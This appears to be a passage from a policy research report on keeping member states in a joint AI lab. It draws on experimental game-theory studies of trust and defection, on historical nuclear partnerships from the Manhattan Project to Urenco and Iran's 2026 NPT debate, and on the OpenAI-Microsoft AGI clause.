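Levitt and colleagues followed the procedure of the first experiment as closely as they could, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped on the first move. They also tested whether their players could reason backwards at all, using a game called "race to 100". Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, because any number the opponent adds leaves the total 1 to 9 short of 100. The same is true of 80,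 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. The winner gets everything, so trust and generosity don't affect the best move.

In 57% of these games, one player reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. Fifteen people played perfectly in both this game and a harder version that allowed numbers up to 10. Those of them who moved first in the centipede game had ten chances to stop at move 1 and took none, so being able to reason backwards isn't enough to make people stop.

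The reason the two groups of chess players behaved so differently is less clear. The players in the first experiment knew that their opponents played chess, whereas those in the second probably assumed it. That seems like a small difference to account for a drop from 69% to 4%. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to making deals, such as agreeing on a draw or splitting the prize money in advance. But Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players also played competitive chess, so this habit doesn't explain the gap between the studies.

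One Grandmaster in the second experiment said he passed because he considered the other player a friend. He would have stopped if his partner "were my enemy and he would use the money to hurt me". Governments in a joint AI lab would also have to judge whether their partners would use what they gained to hurt them, and transformative AI would be far more useful for that than a few hundred dollars.

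### More players and higher stakes

Cooperation is harder to keep up in larger groups. Rapoport, Stein and colleagues (2003), in *Equilibrium play and adaptive learning in a three-person centipede game*, found much less lasting cooperation among three players than two-player experiments had. *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* reports that players came close to stopping immediately when there were three of them, the stakes were unusually high, and they played many times with new partners each time. Because these conditions occurred together, the result does not show how much the stakes alone contributed.

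In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) tested a game in which five players move in turn. The first player can take 10 points or pass, the second can take 20, and so on up to 50 for the fifth. When someone takes, the game ends and the other four get 5 points each. If all five pass, each gets 30.

This game resembles a joint AI lab in that the first two players would do worse by taking than if everyone passed, and only the last two would do better. Each of the 3,003 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose only once whether to take or pass, so nobody could learn from earlier games. That makes the experiment a better guide than those with dozens of repetitions to how governments would behave when building one lab together.

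In the basic version, 61% of participants chose to pass, with fewer passing at later positions. A whole chain had a 7.2% chance of completion. A group of fairly cooperative people can still be fragile, because one person can end the game. If seven lab members each had an independent 90% chance of staying, the chance that all seven stayed would be less than half. Unlike the chain, though, the lab might survive one departure.

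Casal and colleagues also tested promises that nobody enforced. When every player after the first had to tell the player before them whether they would pass, 69% of participants passed and the chance of completing a chain doubled to 14.6%. When promises were optional, 64% passed, not significantly more than without promises. When a promise cost 5 points, most people sent none, and cooperation was no better than in the basic version.

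People who promised to pass kept their word about 80% of the time in all three versions of the experiment. The founders of a joint AI lab could easily adopt compulsory promises by requiring each member to publicly renew its commitment at every stage. But the fifth player gained only £1 by taking instead of passing, and more than 85% of chains would still have failed with compulsory promises.

### Learning to cheat earlier

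The repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat, also tests what people do when they know which round is the last. In some previous experiments, people started cheating in earlier rounds as they played more games, while in others they started in later rounds.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed data from five experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with students in New York. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a new random partner, and earned between $12 and $35. Each group played games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult.

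Players learned in two ways, one of which increased cooperation while the other reduced it. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With practice they settle on a simple plan, which is to cooperate until a certain round as long as the partner does, and then cheat for the rest of the game. This makes the early rounds more cooperative. But a player who expects the partner to start cheating in round 5 does best by starting in round 4, so once people follow such plans, they gradually start cheating earlier.

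Theory predicts this unravelling, but it happens slowly. In the eight-round games, cooperation lasted about six rounds at first and four or five later. With the easier payoffs, nearly 90% of students were still cooperating in the first round of their thirtieth game. In Embrey and colleagues' computer simulations of much longer experience, some cooperation could still survive.

Governments would go through the project only once, so they might behave more like beginners than experienced players. That is reassuring about the early stages, but government analysts could work out from theory and history what the students learned by playing, including that partners tend to cheat near the end.

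A long project has another advantage, which Embrey and colleagues express as the least trust a player needs before cooperation is worthwhile. They compare always cheating with cooperating until the partner cheats. Cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the partner will do the same is above

ℓ / [(H − 1) + ℓ − g]

Here H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from cheating a partner who cooperates, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a partner who cheats. Both g and ℓ are multiples of how much more a player earns per round when both cooperate than when both cheat. With the easier payoffs, g was 1 and ℓ was 1.42, so the required chance was 19% in the eight-round game and 42% in the four-round game. With the harder payoffs, it was 39% over eight rounds and 85% over four.

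The formula predicts first-round behaviour fairly well. The long, difficult game and the short, easy one require about the same amount of trust, and in both, 40% to 60% of students usually cooperated in the first round. The number of rounds seems to matter mainly because a longer game makes cooperation more valuable, and less because people find it hard to think many steps ahead.

In these games the gain from cheating is the same in every round. In a joint AI lab, it would grow as the number of remaining rounds fell. Suppose four rounds remain and the payoffs are the easy ones, so that a member needs to be 42% sure of its partner. If the gain from cheating rose from 1 to 2, the member would need to be 59% sure, and at 3 it would need to be certain. If we add a penalty to the formula, so that anyone who cheated were sure to lose 0.7, the trust required at a gain of 3 would fall from certainty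 to about half.

Hiding which round is the last may not prevent late cheating. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment in which people played against computer programs and the game ended at random. Cooperation should have stayed constant from round to round, but it declined, and some people may have cheated in the round they guessed would be last.

### A fine for stopping

A few experiments have given players something close to an exit penalty. In *Iterated reasoning and welfare-enhancing instruments in the centipede game*, Gerber and Wichardt (2010) let players promise their partner a payment that would discourage them from stopping. In *Commitment-enhancing tools in Centipede games*, Krockow, Takezawa and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with 60 students in Japan and 54 in Britain.

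Their game had eight moves, and each pass cost the player 5 units and gave the partner 11. Before each game, players in one of the groups could each commit to paying their partner a fine of 7 units if they stopped. Because stopping saved only 5 units, a player who accepted the fine no longer had a reason to stop. If both players accepted it, backward induction predicted that they would pass to the end.

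The table gives the average point at which games ended. A value of 9 means that nobody stopped.

| | No fine on offer | Fine on offer, all games | Fine on offer, nobody accepted | Fine on offer, at least one player accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7.23 | 7.27 | 4.74 | 8.45 |
| Britain | 3.76 | 5.18 | 4.59 | 6.79 |

Games lasted much longer when someone had accepted the fine, and in Japan more than 90% of these games reached the end. Part of the difference may be due to who accepts the fine. A player who already intends to cooperate loses little by accepting it, so these games might have lasted longer even without it.

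Comparing the groups is fairer, because the researchers assigned students to them at random. In this comparison, offering the fine made British games longer on average but made almost no difference in Japan. In Britain, even games in which nobody accepted the fine lasted longer than ordinary games, perhaps because the offer made players think about commitment. In Japan, games in which nobody accepted the fine ended much earlier than ordinary games. Krockow and colleagues suggest that Japanese players took a refusal as a sign that their partner meant to stop.

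Many players chose not to be bound by the fine. In Britain, neither player accepted it in 76% of the games where it was available, and both accepted it in only one game out of 180. Members of a joint AI lab could likewise decline an optional exit penalty, and the signal sent by a refusal might do more harm than having no penalty clause at all. Making the penalty a condition of membership would avoid that signal, but some states might then decline to join.

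The researchers also let other players make a kind of deposit, giving up 7 units in advance and getting them back only if the partner stopped. This removed the player's own reason to stop, but paid the partner nothing. Games in which someone made this deposit ended at 6.94 on average in Japan and 5.82 in Britain, earlier than games with an accepted fine. Gerber and Wichardt's players ignored the deposit and used only the payment to the partner. These results fit the argument that a forfeited sum should go to the partner left behind. The comparison isn't exact, because players also lost the 7 units if the game reached its end, while a lab's deposit would normally be returned once the work was finished.

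In Krockow and colleagues' game, the fine and the gain from stopping stayed the same from move to move. In the doubling game that Levitt and colleagues used, the gain grows and could exceed a fixed fine. Suppose a player who stopped there had to pay the other $7. At move 4, the second player would get 32 − 7 = $25 by stopping and 16 + 7 = $23 by passing, because the first player would stop at move 5. The second player would therefore stop at move 4, and neither player would stop earlier. The fine would only postpone the predicted end from the first move to the fourth.

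Two players who reason backwards would reach the end of that game only if the fine at the last move exceeded $64. They would need no fine on earlier moves. But people who fear that their partner will stop too soon might want some protection earlier, and only an experiment could show how much. Experiments with a fine that grows with the pot are hard to find, so the evidence for a rising penalty comes almost entirely from theory.

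### From players to governments

In the centipede game, the total to be shared grows as players keep passing. The last pass in Levitt and colleagues' game raises it from $160 to $320. In the six-stage example of a joint AI lab, a break-up wastes nothing, because a sole winner gets more than the two members would share. This difference could matter a great deal, because Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016), in a review of experiments on the game, list the joint gain from cooperating and the risk of passing among the strongest influences on behaviour. People might stop sooner in a game that resembled the six-stage lab. The centipede results would be a better guide if members believed that a race after the break-up would endanger them all, because they would then have a large joint gain to protect.

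The review also concludes that concern for others best explains cooperation in the game. Healy's *Epistemic Experiments* found that some players care about what others receive, and that in a centipede game with sharply rising sums this changes the game even for players who don't. A government answers to its own citizens and might feel less generous towards a foreign state than one student does towards another. The review also finds that how people play depends strongly on whether they decide as individuals or as groups. Most of these experiments test individuals, while a cabinet decides as a group.

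Generosity also cost little in these experiments. Passing at the last move cost a chess player at most $64, and a player whose partner ended the game early still went home with a little money. A state left behind near the end of an AI project could lose its security. If high stakes helped cause the early stopping in the three-player games, people playing for small sums will seem more reliable than governments would be.

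Players in these experiments are anonymous strangers, so one who stops the game can't lose trade or allies afterwards, as a government might. Governments also know each other's records, which may give them more reason to trust or distrust each other than a student has with a random partner.

Experimental sessions last only an hour or two, so they omit the long preparation for leaving a joint lab. A player who passes in a centipede game visibly lets the partner move next, but a member of a joint lab can appear to cooperate while secretly preparing to leave. In the experiments with fines, the experimenters also held all the money and deducted the fine themselves, so a player who stopped could not refuse to pay.

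## Nuclear partnerships that broke or held as a weapon came within reach

Nuclear partnerships are the best historical record of how governments behave when shared work leads towards a decisive weapon, and the stakes were far higher than in any experiment. The United States cut Britain off from much of the work on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union later did the same to China. North Korea left the treaty that barred it from building a bomb. Since 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have shared a technology that can make bomb material, and none has left the partnership to build a weapon with it.

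### How Britain lost its lead

Britain began with a lead in theoretical work but not in funding. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons estimated earlier. The journal article *Crucial? Helpful? Practically Nil?* credits their memorandum with strengthening Britain's voice in its talks with the Americans. In July 1941 a secret British study, the MAUD report, concluded that a bomb was feasible. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the report as instrumental in prodding the United States into serious work.

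In October 1941 President Roosevelt proposed to Winston Churchill that their countries coordinate their atomic programmes or run them jointly. The British were slow to reply, and offered to exchange information but not to merge the programmes. They doubted that the Americans could keep the secret, and many of them thought their own project was better. Robert Norris, biographer of the American project's later head, General Leslie Groves, calls the British attitude in these years "condescending".

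Britain changed its mind once it began to fall behind. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and urged him to agree to a merger while the country still had something to offer. Churchill and Roosevelt had already agreed in June to share information without restriction, but they put nothing in writing. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that without a written agreement, the Americans in charge of the US project could be unaware of the policy or pretend to be.

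By the end of 1942 the Americans were far ahead. On 2 December a team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and the US Army was taking over the project to build factories. Twelve days later James Conant, one of the scientists who supervised the American programme, wrote a letter arguing for excluding the British from most of the later work. Conant thought the only good reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing material for a bomb, so he argued that giving it the methods would not help.

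Conant also assessed the possible drawbacks of exclusion. Canada could refuse to supply heavy water, which some reactors need, but the Americans could manage without it. Losing Canadian uranium would be more serious until the United States was sure of its own supply. The British would "certainly be displeased". His assessment is close to a calculation of leaving value, and the drawbacks he listed were small.

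One of them was already shrinking. The committee in charge of the American programme reported the next day that it had enough ore under its control. The committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942) put the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million, including $150 million for one plant to separate uranium and $100 million for reactors to make plutonium. Britain could not easily match that spending during the war.

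The weapon was still years away. The committee saw an extremely small chance of producing bombs at the desired rate before June 1944 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The Americans restricted the exchange because they no longer needed much help, wanted to keep the work secret, and suspected that Britain was thinking of its commercial position after the war. The change from research to production gave them an obvious time to do it. Being closer to a weapon also contributed, mainly by making the secrets more valuable.

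### What Britain could do about it

In January 1943 the Americans told Britain that they would share only information it could use in the current war. Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". The State Department's *List of papers* records that he wrote again on 27 February and 20 March. British officials considered building the plants at home, but this would have taken scarce labour and materials from the war effort, so Britain could not credibly threaten to finish alone.

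Churchill had to rely on his relationship with Roosevelt. On 26 May he told Anderson that the president had agreed to resume the exchange on the understanding that the weapon would be available for the war, according to a catalogue entry at the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The two leaders signed a formal agreement at Quebec on 19 August.

Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb against each other, and from using it against anyone else or passing information to third parties without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, while "ad hoc arrangements" would cover the design and running of large plants. Britain also accepted that the US president would set the terms for sharing any commercial advantages between the two countries after the war.

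The agreement had no exit clause, notice period or penalty. It also left Groves room to keep the British out of the most advanced work, and Norris says Groves used its "ad hoc" wording to do so. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, was able to visit the plutonium plant at Hanford once. But Wellerstein notes that British scientists made major contributions at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and learned a lot about plutonium there. They took that knowledge home after the war, and the United States could not take it away from them by law.

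### A promise that neither side could end alone

Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park on 19 September 1944. Their aide-mémoire provided for full collaboration on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, this meant neither country could leave without the other's consent, so if promises of this kind could keep a stronger partner from leaving, this one should have.

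The agreement in Roosevelt's aide-mémoire with the British lasted less than two years. Roosevelt had made it without consulting the people who ran the project. Vannevar Bush, the senior science official in Washington, complained a few days later that he was "appalled" because the president seemed to have only partly thought the matter through (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*). When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the aide-mémoire, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

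In a later summary, the State Department wrote that the successful use of the bomb and the Japanese surrender caused a "new orientation" in atomic relations with Britain. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which banned sharing secret atomic information with any foreign country. The two governments had kept their wartime agreements secret, so most of the members who voted for the ban did not know that it broke a promise. The British government did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954.

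The United States lost almost nothing at first by leaving. Britain depended on American loans and wanted American troops in Europe, so it was in no position to retaliate. The historian Turchetti argues that wartime disputes about sharing had already made officials less willing to pool knowledge and led to the American preference for a monopoly. If so, the break resulted partly from several years of distrust, not just from American success.

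If the agreement behind a joint AI lab were secret, as the wartime nuclear agreements were, a penalty for leaving would be hard to enforce. The penalty would need support from parliaments and courts as well as leaders, and parliaments and courts can't defend an agreement they haven't seen.

### Why the Americans came back

Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. That year the diplomat Roger Makins asked the State Department to say that it had no objection to the British programme and, if possible, to endorse it. He also suggested that the McMahon Act might cover only information on developments since its passage. The American official he spoke to could see "no possible legal basis" for that reading. A member left behind by a joint AI lab might also seek good terms with a stronger former partner, as Britain did.

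The Americans did need one thing from Britain, its share of the uranium that the two countries had jointly bought from the Belgian Congo during the war. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of that share for two years, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return it received limited information on a list of agreed subjects. The deal was so secret that three years later an MP was still asking whether Britain had lost its wartime rights (Hansard, 1951).

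Even this small exchange made some Americans uneasy. In 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, raised the alarm when he "discovered" that Britain was working on weapons and plutonium. Bush replied in *British Plutonium Production* that Britain had kept to the arrangements made in January. Talks about closer cooperation followed, but they were badly set back in early 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had been one of its scientists at Los Alamos, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

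Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let the president share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, a condition only Britain met. The United States and Britain signed a new defence agreement the next day.

| Period | Relative position | Who wanted closer sharing | Result |
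|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | Britain ahead in theory | United States | Britain declined to merge |
| Mid-1942 | United States catching up fast | Britain | An unwritten promise |
| Early 1943 | United States far ahead | Britain | United States restricted exchange |
| August 1943 | United States far ahead, but at war alongside Britain | Britain | Quebec Agreement, with limits on plant information |
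| 1946 | United States alone had the bomb | Britain | McMahon Act ended most exchange |
| January 1948 | United States ahead but short of ore | Both, for different reasons | Limited exchange |
| 1958 | Britain had its own hydrogen bomb | Both | Full military cooperation |

Until 1946, the partner that was ahead usually had less interest in sharing. An exception came in 1943, when Roosevelt agreed to resume the exchange although he had little technical need to do so. Britain's hydrogen bomb was only one reason for the change in 1958. Washington also wanted stronger allies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which showed that it could probably build missiles able to reach American cities.

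The return of nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States suggests a way to discourage a stronger partner from leaving. Britain made exclusion less useful by showing that it could get the weapon anyway, even though it could not punish the United States. Each member of a joint AI lab could similarly keep enough staff, chips and copies of the work to continue if the host took over. But the same preparations would make it easier for each member to leave.

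### The Soviet Union leaves before China can finish

China wanted the bomb for protection and status. The United States had made atomic threats against it during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, as the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* explains. Mao Zedong also expected nuclear weapons to raise China's standing. China had uranium and some trained physicists but very little nuclear industry. The Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1949.

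Soviet nuclear aid to China began with civil science. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to supply reactors and a cyclotron, a machine for research in nuclear physics, and China agreed to sell the Soviets surplus uranium. On 15 October 1957 the two countries signed the New Defence Technical Accord, in which, according to the Nuclear Museum, Moscow promised a short-range ballistic missile and a prototype atomic bomb. Soviet weapon designers went to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how a bomb works.

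Moscow never delivered the prototype. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership told the Chinese that it would not send the sample bomb or the technical data (*Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, 1959, Wilson Center). It said that Western countries might use such help as an excuse to abandon the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. It also promised that Soviet weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war broke out, so China did not need its own. The Soviet Union recalled its experts from China in the summer of 1960, and the last of its nuclear advisers had left by August.

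China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years later. The project's code name, 596, came from the year and month of the Soviet letter. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) concludes that the end of Soviet aid was a significant setback but came "far too late" to stop China. The Soviet Union had already helped China build a comprehensive nuclear industry.

A member that expected to be cut off from a joint AI lab would therefore want to know what it had already received. The Soviet Union had saved its most direct help for last, much as a lab might hold back its best model weights. But the training, the reactor and the equipment for an enrichment plant (which makes uranium rich enough in uranium-235 for fuel or bombs) proved worth more to China in the long run than the sample bomb it never received. A plan that limits access only at the end may leave a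 partner able to fill the gap for itself.

China's nearness to the weapon only partly explains the Soviet decision. China was more than five years from a test when the letter arrived, and the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb, was not racing China to get it. Shen and Xia connect the aid to Nikita Khrushchev's position at home. He needed Chinese support in 1957, when rivals had just tried to remove him, and needed it much less by 1959. They also point to a quarrel over an American Sidewinder missile that China had captured and failed to hand over for study.

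Moscow also had reason to worry about what China would do with the bomb. China had shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, and the Soviet Union did not want its ally to drag it into a war with the United States. Ending the aid before China could finish a bomb fits Powell's account of shifting power, in which a state acts while it is still stronger. But the Soviet Union could equally have ended the aid as part of a bargain with the West over nuclear testing, and the surviving letter gives only the official Soviet reason.

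The accord set no penalty that China could collect, but the Soviet Union lost the alliance. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* counts the refusal of nuclear help among the most important causes of the split between the two countries, though it warns that nobody can measure exactly how much each cause contributed. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers were fighting on the border. The loss was enormous, but it was slow and uncertain, and the Soviet leaders of 1959 may not have expected it.

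### North Korea and three months' notice

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. It is an arms-control agreement rather than a joint project, so a state that leaves takes no shared work with it. But the treaty has an exit clause, which a member has used on the way to building a bomb.

Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The article sets no penalty for withdrawing and does not require the state to give up material or equipment it acquired as a member.

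North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, found that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had admitted, and asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The United States opened talks, and on 11 June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it.

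The notice period worked well in that case because it gave other governments time to make staying more attractive. Under a deal signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. But North Korea had also gained substantial rewards by threatening to leave.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments rejected that argument, and NPT members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

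The legal dispute made little practical difference. North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, and said later in 2003 that it had finished extracting plutonium from them. A full three months' notice would have taken up much of the time North Korea needed for the extraction, but would not have stopped it.

| Date | What North Korea did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Announced withdrawal | The IAEA reported it to the Security Council in February |
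| April 2003 | Stayed out of the treaty | The Council discussed the matter and imposed nothing |
| July 2006 | Tested missiles | The Council restricted trade in missile goods |
| 9 October 2006 | Tested a nuclear device | Five days later, the Council imposed an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on luxury goods |
| 2016–2017 | Tested three more nuclear devices | The Council banned most exports and capped oil supplies |

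The main UN sanctions came three years and nine months after North Korea's withdrawal, in response to its nuclear test rather than the withdrawal itself. They grew harsher as the programme advanced, but nobody had agreed on the increases beforehand. By then North Korea already had the weapons it wanted, which made stronger action dangerous. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, weakened the sanctions by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

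North Korea could also expect only modest penalties for leaving the treaty. It had already lost the fuel oil, so it could not lose the oil by leaving. A partner that withdraws benefits to put pressure on a member also reduces what that member gains by staying, and has less to threaten it with afterwards.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it was close to having enough plutonium for several bombs, so being close to a weapon probably influenced its decision. Fear also influenced it. President George W. Bush had named North Korea part of an "axis of evil" a year earlier, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, another country on that list. A government in that position might want a bomb as soon as possible even if it expected no lasting advantage from having one.

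### Iran's threats in 2026

Iran has been threatening to become the second state to leave the NPT. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations, the first such referral of Iran in two decades. Of the board's 35 members, 23 voted in favour and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah.

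Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill on 20 September to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's security committee, said members would urgently pass such a law once the state decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for discussing withdrawal and reviewing defence doctrine.

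By late November, Iran had not decided to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said on the 23rd that nobody had told the ministry of a decision and that Iran remained a member, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* adds that there was no sign of a formal notice, so the three-month notice period under Article X had not begun.

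Iran is close enough to a weapon that its leaving the treaty would matter. It has enriched uranium to 60%, well above what power stations normally need but below the roughly 90% associated with weapons. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* points out that leaving the treaty would not by itself mean it had decided to build one.

The stated reasons for leaving the NPT concern attacks on Iran more than its technical progress. The United States and Israel began a campaign of strikes on 28 February 2026. According to Mehr News' *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, a supporter of the bill, told parliament that after these attacks membership offered Iran nothing but harm. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, described withdrawal as a possible response to further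 threats.

Haji Deligani's complaint points to the same weakness as North Korea's lost fuel oil, because a member state that already faces sanctions and air strikes has less to fear from leaving. Partners in a joint AI lab could make a similar mistake if they cut a member's access or froze its deposit because they suspected it of planning to leave, since it would then have less to lose by going.

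Iran may still have something to lose by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and China, its most powerful friends, voted with it in Vienna, but the Kremlin does not want it to leave, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Withdrawal could also bring new attacks during the notice period, since Iran's enemies would know roughly how long they had to act. A state that fears a strike may therefore gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving.

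### Why nobody left Urenco to build a bomb

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Each had been working on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. They agreed to develop the technology together and to sell enriched uranium as fuel for power stations. They created a company, Urenco, which built plants in all three countries. The British and Dutch governments each took a third of the company, and German industry took the rest.

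This partnership had several features that make a late exit possible. Each country had trained staff, the designs and a working plant on its own soil. Enriching natural uranium to the level of reactor fuel takes well over half the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a host state that seized its plant and rearranged the centrifuges could probably have made bomb material within months. West Germany and the Netherlands were in that position for decades, but neither seized its plant.

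The treaty forbids the partners from using their joint work to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them. A committee of the three governments oversees the venture and must agree on important decisions, such as transfers of technology. European and international inspectors check the plants. These controls would have made a secret exit difficult, but none could have physically stopped a government from taking over a plant.

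A better explanation is that the partners had little to gain by leaving. Britain already had nuclear weapons and other sources of material for them. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make any, and it depended on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence. An attempt to build a bomb would have alarmed both the Soviet Union and West Germany's allies. The Netherlands had the same American protection and little interest in a bomb of its own.

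Staying also gave the partners much of what they wanted. They earned money from selling fuel, shared the cost of better centrifuges, and no longer depended entirely on the United States for enriched uranium. A West German government that wanted to keep a nuclear option open for the distant future already had much of the necessary technology as a member, so leaving would have gained it only the weapon itself while exposing it to all of the risks.

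Urenco also survived disputes. In the 1970s Dutch politicians objected strongly to supplying fuel for reactors that West Germany planned to build in Brazil, because Brazil might use its nuclear programme for weapons. The quarrel lasted for years, but no partner left over it. Losing the market would have hurt a partner far more than losing money or influence in one contract.

The worst breach came from an individual rather than a government. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972 and had access to secret centrifuge designs at Almelo. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what he had copied to build an enrichment programme, which helped Pakistan to test nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he never went to prison in the Netherlands, and an appeal court overturned the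 conviction two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Khan's case applies to a joint AI lab more directly than the rest of Urenco's history. He needed years and a large national effort to turn drawings into working centrifuges, whereas someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product. An exit penalty on members would do nothing about a thief working for a state that had never joined.

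### Few cases and many causes

These cases are famous because they ended in a bomb, a broken alliance or a surprisingly durable company, so they are not a random sample. A partner that considered leaving, weighed the consequences and quietly stayed would leave much less evidence, so the record may make exit look more common than it is. The record also includes no joint weapons project among equals. The United States and the Soviet Union were each much stronger than the partner they cut off, and could expect to manage without it.

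None of the breaks came in the last stage before a weapon. The gap between each break and the first bomb test that followed was at least two and a half years:

| Break | First test that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| United States restricts exchange with Britain, December 1942 | United States, July 1945 | 2 years 7 months |
| McMahon Act, August 1946 | Britain, October 1952 | 6 years 2 months |
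| Soviet Union refuses the prototype, June 1959 | China, October 1964 | 5 years 4 months |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, January 2003 | North Korea, October 2006 | 3 years 9 months |

Founders of a joint AI lab could read this in two ways. Partners may leave well before the end, as they do when cooperation unravels in the six-stage example. Or they may leave for political reasons, with the state of the technology affecting only how much is at stake. Four dates are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially when a war, a leadership struggle or the threat of an invasion was under way.

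The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and the United States did not use it to secure a permanent lead. If advanced AI let its first holder keep pulling ahead, the temptation to leave a joint project would be stronger than in any of these cases. Bomb material also requires large plants that take years to build, which gave rivals a chance to respond. A state that left with a model's weights might give its rivals much less time.

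The largest gap in this record is that it contains no test of a penalty the partners had agreed on and secured beforehand. The wartime agreements, the Soviet accord with China and Article X set no penalty for leaving, whether fixed or rising. Other governments decided what to do only after a partner had left, and usually did little until a bomb test forced them to act. These cases therefore show only how weak an improvised penalty can be.

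## The OpenAI–Microsoft clause tied to artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in advance how a breakthrough would change their obligations to each other, though they too set no exit penalty. From 2019 until April 2026, a clause made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies revised the clause twice before removing it, and OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force.

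### A release at the threshold

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, according to GeekWire, it received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing. The licence covered what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (TechYes, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

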